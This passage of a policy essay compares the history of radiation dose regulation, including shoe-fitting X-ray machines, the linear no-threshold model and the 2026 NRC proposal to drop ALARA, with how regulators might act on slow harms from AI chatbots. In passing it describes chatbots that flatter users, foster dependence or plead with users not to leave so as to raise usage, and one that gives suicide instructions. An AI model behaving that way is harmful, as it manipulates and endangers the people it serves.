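Courts have sometimes divided responsibility by market share instead. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a woman with cancer whose mother had taken DES, a hormone drug, while pregnant with her. She could not identify which company had made the pills. The court allowed her to sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. This approach suits AI less well because chatbots, unlike the essentially identical DES pills, may differ greatly in how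 often they flatter users or encourage dependence. It also addresses uncertainty about who made a product, but a depressed chatbot user may know which products were involved and still be unable to show that any of them caused the illness.

A fund could compensate people without establishing what caused each case. *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship*, a study of tobacco lawsuits, recommends a relief fund for victims of smoking because the burden of proof has fallen on the people harmed. If a good study showed that chatbots had caused 25,000 of 525,000 cases of depression, companies could pay the cost of 25,000 treatments, each contributing according to how much its product was used and the measured effect of that use. Dividing the money equally among all 525,000 patients would give each about 5 per cent of the cost of treatment. Spending it on mental health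 services open to all of them would probably do more good.

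## How much evidence regulators required before acting

A compensation fund pays people after harm has occurred, but to prevent a slow, diffuse harm, a regulator has to act while the evidence is incomplete. Radiation regulators have set limits since the 1930s, and the evidence they required has changed over time. At first they looked for visible injuries. By the late 1950s they were acting on cancer risks too small to measure, and in 2026 Americans are arguing about how far that caution should go.

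### Tolerance doses

The first limits were based on observations of skin. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated the doses of X-ray staff who appeared healthy, and proposed a monthly limit of one hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. The reddening dose is about 600 R, so his limit was about 6 R a month, or 0.2 R a day. In 1934 an international committee recommended a limit of 0.2 R a day, and its American counterpart chose 0.1 R. Specialists called such a limit a tolerance dose because they believed a healthy person could tolerate it indefinitely.

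A small number of workers without visible injuries is reasonable evidence that a dose does not burn people, but not that it is safe from causing cancer, which might take decades to appear. Someone who received 0.1 R on 250 working days a year accumulated 25 R, or about 250 mSv, five times the current American annual limit for workers. After ten years the total was 2.5 Sv, and the worker's skin might still look normal. At the rate RERF estimates for bomb survivors exposed at age 30, that dose would more than double the risk of dying from a solid cancer at age 70.

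### The standard for shoe machines

In 1946 the American Standards Association, an industry body, set a "safe standard or tolerance dose" for shoe-fitting fluoroscopes. It limited the dose to the feet to 2 R per five-second exposure and limited children to 12 exposures a year. A child's feet could therefore receive in five seconds as much as the American tolerance dose allowed a worker in 20 days. The comparison is a little unfair because feet are less sensitive than the rest of the body. But the most common timer setting was 20 seconds. At that setting, a machine that just met the standard would give 8 R per exposure, and 12 exposures would give 96 R a year instead of 24.

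More than 60 per cent of the machines inspectors examined exceeded even this limit. New York State adopted similar rules in 1948, and other states and cities began to follow. According to ORAU, manufacturers worried about having to meet a different standard in each place, so they asked an association of government workplace-health specialists to write a uniform one. The association issued it in 1950, and manufacturers could then advertise that their machines complied.

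Parents could easily assume that a compliant machine was safe, although nobody had followed up any children to find out. Companies could advertise compliance with a standard for AI companions to the same effect if regulators wrote it before anyone had measured the products' long-term effects.

### Bans without a study of customers

By the early 1950s the American College of Surgeons, the American College of Radiology and other professional bodies had warned against continuing to use shoe-fitting X-ray machines. The District of Columbia allowed only licensed physiotherapists to operate them. A few years later Massachusetts required the operator to be a licensed physician, and probably few shoe shops employed one. In 1957 Pennsylvania became the first state to ban the machines.

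Nobody had studied the customers. Officials could draw on measurements of the machines, injuries to a few people who worked with them, and general knowledge of X-rays. Mackenzie's paper on fluoroscopy and breast cancer would not be published for another eight years.

This was enough to justify a ban because the machines had so little benefit that even a small chance of cancer outweighed it. In at least one survey, shoe salesmen regarded them as a sales gimmick. But how much evidence to require was a political choice as well as a scientific one. Canada and Britain had access to the same published evidence, yet Duffin and Hayter could find no legislation against the machines in either country, and some shops there were still using them in 1970.

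Banning fluoroscopes in tuberculosis sanatoria in 1945 would have deprived patients of a standard treatment for a deadly disease. But doctors could have reduced the dose to the breast by turning patients to face away from the X-ray tube and keeping each examination to the recommended ten seconds. Because these measures would have preserved the treatment, doctors didn't need proof that the X-rays caused cancer before adopting them.

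### Acting on a risk too small to measure

In the 1950s specialists gave up the idea that people could tolerate a certain dose indefinitely. Experiments on fruit flies had found that mutations rose in proportion to dose, with no obvious threshold, and leukaemia had increased among the atomic bomb survivors. By the end of the decade, American advisers had cut the limit for workers to an average of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", according to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

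The assumption behind this advice became known as the linear no-threshold model (LNT). Regulators can use it to estimate risks that no study could detect. If 1 Sv adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer, 50 mSv adds 0.25 points and 1 mSv adds 0.005. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it used such estimates to set the limit for workers. It aimed to make a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in jobs without radiation.

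The NRC acknowledged in 1991 that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted LNT as a matter of policy because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold, and so treated every dose as potentially harmful until someone showed otherwise. This reversed the burden of proof from 1934, when the committees had treated a dose as acceptable if they could see no injuries.

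The ICRP's advice now rests on three principles:

- justification, which means that a decision to expose people must do more good than harm
- limitation, which means keeping each person's dose below a fixed limit
- optimisation, or ALARA, which means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account

The test of justification rules out a shoe-fitting fluoroscope at any dose but allows a chest X-ray for a patient with suspected pneumonia. ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") then requires the hospital to avoid unnecessary repeats and excessive settings. ALARA entered American practice in 1971, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

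The word "reasonably" in ALARA is meant to prevent endless reductions. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon LNT as the main basis of its standards. Among other things, the petitioners wanted to abolish ALARA, double the worker limit to 10 rem and raise the public limit to match, arguing that low doses are good for people. In 2021 the NRC refused, finding no compelling evidence for that theory. It added that a plant complies with ALARA if it takes reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, even if they are not the lowest possible.

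### The American dispute over ALARA

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order described the existing models as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

The NRC published its response in July 2026. It kept the linear model because it could find no accepted alternative ready for use in regulation. It also rejected the idea of a safe threshold for cancer. A 2020 analysis it cited concluded that any such threshold could be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of a worker's annual limit. But the NRC proposed to remove every reference to ALARA from its rules and replace the principle with a "graded approach", in which specified doses trigger specified duties.

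Its examples for workers are as follows:

| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must or may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.1 rem (1 mSv) | Must train the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 0.5 rem (5 mSv) | Must monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Above 5 rem (50 mSv), the limit | May use a special procedure for planned higher doses |

The duties to train and monitor workers already exist. The main change is that employers would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses between these steps. The lawyers Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) explain in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* that the special procedure would allow up to twice the limit in one year, as long as the worker's five-year total stayed within five times the limit.

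Employers could use a cost test to decide whether a further measure is reasonable. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars, as an example. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. Suppose 20 workers each receive 0.2 rem during a repair, and a shield would halve their doses. The shield would avoid 2 person-rem, which is worth $10,400 by this test. If it cost $50,000, the employer could leave it out.

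The price is the value society places on preventing a death multiplied by the cancer risk per rem. At the NRC's rounded risk of 0.05 per cent per rem, $5,200 corresponds to about $10 million for each death prevented. This calculation depends on LNT, because avoiding small doses would be worth nothing if they were harmless.

The NRC argues for replacing ALARA because it no longer has a reasonable stopping point. Plants differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a rem, and generally spend much more than $5,200. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agrees and says people simply drove doses as low as possible: "The 'reasonable' part got lost," she told Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, makes the same complaint. In its comments on the proposal, the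 America First Policy Institute (2026) supports replacing ALARA and wants the NRC to review LNT and the dose limits further.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) criticizes the proposal for keeping LNT while dropping ALARA. It argues that if every dose carries some risk, removing the duty to reduce doses will allow avoidable cancers. *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026) asks the NRC to withdraw the proposal. It calls the graded approach "nebulous" and objects that plants would judge for themselves which measures were worth the cost.

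The critics also doubt that doses would stay low. David Richardson, who led the 2023 analysis of nuclear workers, told Pappas that someone who received the full 5 rem every year of a career would have a 20 per cent higher lifetime risk of cancer. The US workplace safety agency generally considers one death per 1,000 workers a significant risk. But few workers come close to the limit. The average total dose in Richardson's study was 17.7 milligray, about a third of what the limit allows in a single year, so something other than the limit must have kept doses down. ALARA probably helped, but better equipment may have too, and there is no comparison group of workers without such a rule.

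The US Department of Energy has stopped using ALARA, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). Researchers could soon compare its workers' doses before and after the change.

The NRC's financial case is weak. The agency expects its proposal to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year combined. At $5,200 per person-rem, ignoring inflation since 2014, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel the saving. Spread over 100,000 workers, that is 0.02 rem each, or two chest X-rays. The total increase corresponds to about one projected cancer death a year, a notional figure under UNSCEAR's advice. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who thinks people have consistently misinterpreted ALARA, told Nuclear News that the savings were "quite small" and that workers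 might demand higher pay if their doses rose.

For the public, the NRC would raise the level of airborne and liquid releases that triggers corrective action from 10 to 25 millirem a year (0.1 to 0.25 mSv). It estimates that 70 years of exposure at the higher level would add 0.09 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, compared with 0.04 at the lower level. Plants could propose their own, higher level, up to the public limit of 100 millirem, if reducing releases further cost too much.

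A less noticed change would, according to Kriha and colleagues, let employers note that a worker's dose was below 10 per cent of the level that requires monitoring, without writing down the number. If that level is 0.5 rem a year, a worker could receive up to 0.05 rem (0.5 mSv) every year without a recorded figure. Over 40 years this could add up to 20 mSv, more than the average total in Richardson's study. Such a note is better than the false zeros in Canada's registry, but it would still make future studies of low doses less precise, and those are the studies that could settle the argument about LNT.

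The NRC has identified a problem with how people apply ALARA, and a price per person-rem is a sensible answer because everyone can see it and dispute it. But the NRC still has to publish much of the guidance, and the proposal does not make clear whether a plant would have to adopt a measure that costs less than $5,200 per person-rem. If so, the new system would be close to what ALARA was meant to be. If not, the main protection would be the dose limit, and under the NRC's own model a dose at that limit still carries some risk.

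The NRC had not issued a final rule by 1 September 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives its expected date as 17 February 2027. The NRC had received more than 1,750 comments when the comment period closed on 31 August, and it must respond to the significant ones.

### The argument for acting on AI before proof

A similar argument for precaution can be made about AI:

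1. Heavy use of AI could plausibly cause slow harms, such as depression or loss of skill.
2. Studies cannot soon establish whether small harms of this kind are real.
3. While researchers wait for results, people's exposure continues to grow.
4. Precautions are cheap.
5. Regulators should therefore require precautions now.

How convincing this is depends on the harm and on the precaution.

**Plausibility.** The evidence of harm is good for learning, as the trial of mathematics tutors showed, but weak and mixed for depression.

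Radiation regulators in the 1950s already knew that large doses of X-rays killed people and that smaller ones caused mutations in animals, so the only doubt was how much harm a low dose did. With chatbots, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Conversational agents slightly reduced depressive symptoms in trials with older adults, so it is also plausible that chatbots prevent depression. Plausibility alone could therefore justify subsidising chatbots as easily as restricting them.

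There is also no basis for extrapolating from heavy users to light ones. Suppose a good study found that people who use a chatbot for four hours a day have a relative risk of depression of 1.4. What does this mean for ten million people who use one for 15 minutes a day, of whom 500,000 would otherwise become depressed this year? The answer depends on the shape of the dose-response relationship, as these invented figures show:

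| Assumption | Relative risk at 15 minutes a day | Change in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk rises in proportion to use | 1.025 | 12,500 more |
| No harm below two hours a day | 1.00 | None |
| Light use helps and heavy use harms | 0.97 | 15,000 fewer |

Discouraging light use would prevent 12,500 cases under the first assumption and cause 15,000 under the last. Regulators had data from atomic bomb survivors and decades of experiments when they chose to assume that radiation risk rises in proportion to dose. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, so regulators who have evidence only about heavy users should limit their measures to heavy users.

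Even a huge observational study could hardly confirm a relative risk of 1.02 for depression, because weak confounding could explain it. A regulator that waited for proof of such an effect could wait forever. But a randomised trial can show within a school term whether pupils learn less with a particular AI tutor, so a school authority could reasonably ask for a trial before buying it.

A harm that no study can confirm also cannot be completely ruled out, so a precaution against it could become permanent. A regulator should therefore announce in advance what would end the precaution. For example, it could lift a restriction if a good study put the upper confidence limit for the relative risk below 1.05. An expiry date has a similar effect. Officials in New York and Los Angeles introduced school restrictions without proof of long-term harm, but the restrictions cover only one school year. Without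 good measurements during that year, officials will not know whether to renew them.

More than a billion people use AI, so a harm could affect many of them before a study finished. Such a delay matters more if the harm is lasting. The mutations that lead to cancer stay in the body after exposure ends, so under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model each year's dose adds to the lifetime risk. A user's mood might recover within weeks of giving up a chatbot, which would make a five-year delay less serious. A child who never learns to write an essay without help might have more trouble catching up. Nobody has yet measured recovery in either case.

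Waiting also lets people keep benefiting. For some users, a chatbot is the only emotional support available in the middle of the night, and a restriction would take it away whether or not the chatbot was harming anyone else.

The burden of precautions is the least reliable part of the argument, because it varies so much. The mathematics tutor that gave hints avoided the loss of learning that the standard tutor caused. Replacing answers with hints is like having the tuberculosis patient face away from the X-ray tube, because it removes the suspected cause and keeps the benefit. Capping everyone's hours of AI use is more like banning the sanatorium fluoroscopes, because it would take away the benefits too.

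A simple rule shows how cost affects the evidence that a regulator should require. A precaution is worth taking if

probability that the harm is real > cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose that heavy chatbot use, if it is harmful at all, causes 25,000 cases of depression a year. A design change would prevent them all, but its drawbacks are as bad as 500 cases, so it is worth making if the probability of harm is above 2 per cent (500 ÷ 25,000). A cap on hours would also prevent them all, but it would deprive so many people of help that its drawbacks are as bad as 10,000 cases. A regulator would need to be more than 40 per cent confident that heavy use is harmful before imposing it. Real drawbacks and probabilities are hard to estimate, but the rule shows why weak evidence can justify changing a product without justifying a ban.

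The dispute over ALARA is a reason to be wary of general duties to minimise. If a law required companies to keep emotional reliance on chatbots as low as reasonably achievable, a company afraid of lawsuits might have its chatbot refuse to discuss divorce, or attach a warning to every sympathetic reply. Each step would reduce the "dose" a little further, and nobody could say when to stop. The NRC can propose a value of $5,200 for each person-rem avoided because it has a unit of dose and an estimate of the risk per unit. Nobody can put a dollar value on avoiding one flattering reply from an AI. Until somebody can, regulators would do better to require specific measures than open-ended reduction.

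The principle of justification carries over more easily, because regulators can apply it to one feature at a time. A companion chatbot might plead with users who try to end a conversation. Like the shoe-fitting fluoroscope, this feature helps the company, in this case by boosting its usage figures, but does almost nothing for the user. A regulator could ban it on modest evidence without restricting the rest of the product.

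### An illustration of graded precautions for AI

The following scheme is only an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. Its fixed steps are modeled on the NRC's, but they depend on the strength of the evidence rather than on a worker's dose, because nobody knows how harm varies with the dose of AI.

| Step | Evidence | Action | When the action ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Millions of regular users and a plausible slow harm | Keep dated records of use, preserve retired models, publish user numbers by age | When few people use the product |
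| 2 | A signal, such as similar case reports or an association in a large survey | Independent study of a harm and dose measure named in advance, with data from the company | When a study large enough to find an effect of the agreed size finds none |
| 3 | A randomised trial shows a harmful change, or several cohorts that measured earlier health agree | Change the design or default settings, for a random half of users first | When the comparison shows that the change does not help |
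| 4 | Independent studies find lasting harm that rises with dose, and design changes have not removed it | Limits on the feature, or for the affected group | After a fixed period, unless the regulator renews them with new evidence |

Regulators need more evidence to impose limits than to start studies, because false alarms can do more harm when they lead to limits. Researchers who compare many measures of use with many harms will find some associations by chance. Unnecessary studies would waste some money, but unnecessary limits could deprive millions of people of something useful.

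By these criteria, depression among heavy chatbot users is at step 2. A large survey found an association, but the follow-up did not confirm it. The fall in adenoma detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics is also at step 2, because the study had no comparison clinics. The standard mathematics tutor is at step 3, and the researchers have already tested the obvious design change. Flattery is also at step 3, because two randomised experiments found that it made people less willing to repair a conflict. Nothing has reached step 4, because no study has yet shown a lasting harm.

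Sudden dangers, such as a chatbot that gives a user instructions for suicide, would need immediate action outside this scheme. Existing incident-reporting laws suit those cases better than they suit slow harms.

One weakness of the scheme is that a company could stay at step 2 for years by delaying access to its data. It would help to set a deadline after which the regulator could require a design change anyway. Experts would also disagree about whether a study was good enough to count. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supports the NRC's move to graded rules but told Nuclear News that some of the changes may be "just a different type of subjectivity". She would give workers individual monitors at 0.1 rem a year, not 0.5. People would have similar disagreements about every row of the table, but they could at least see which criterion was in dispute.

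Companies might also advertise a low step as proof of safety, as the makers of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes did with the standards of 1946 and 1950. But a product may be at step 1 only because nobody has studied it. The regulator could require any company that advertises its step to state how many users researchers have followed, and for how long.
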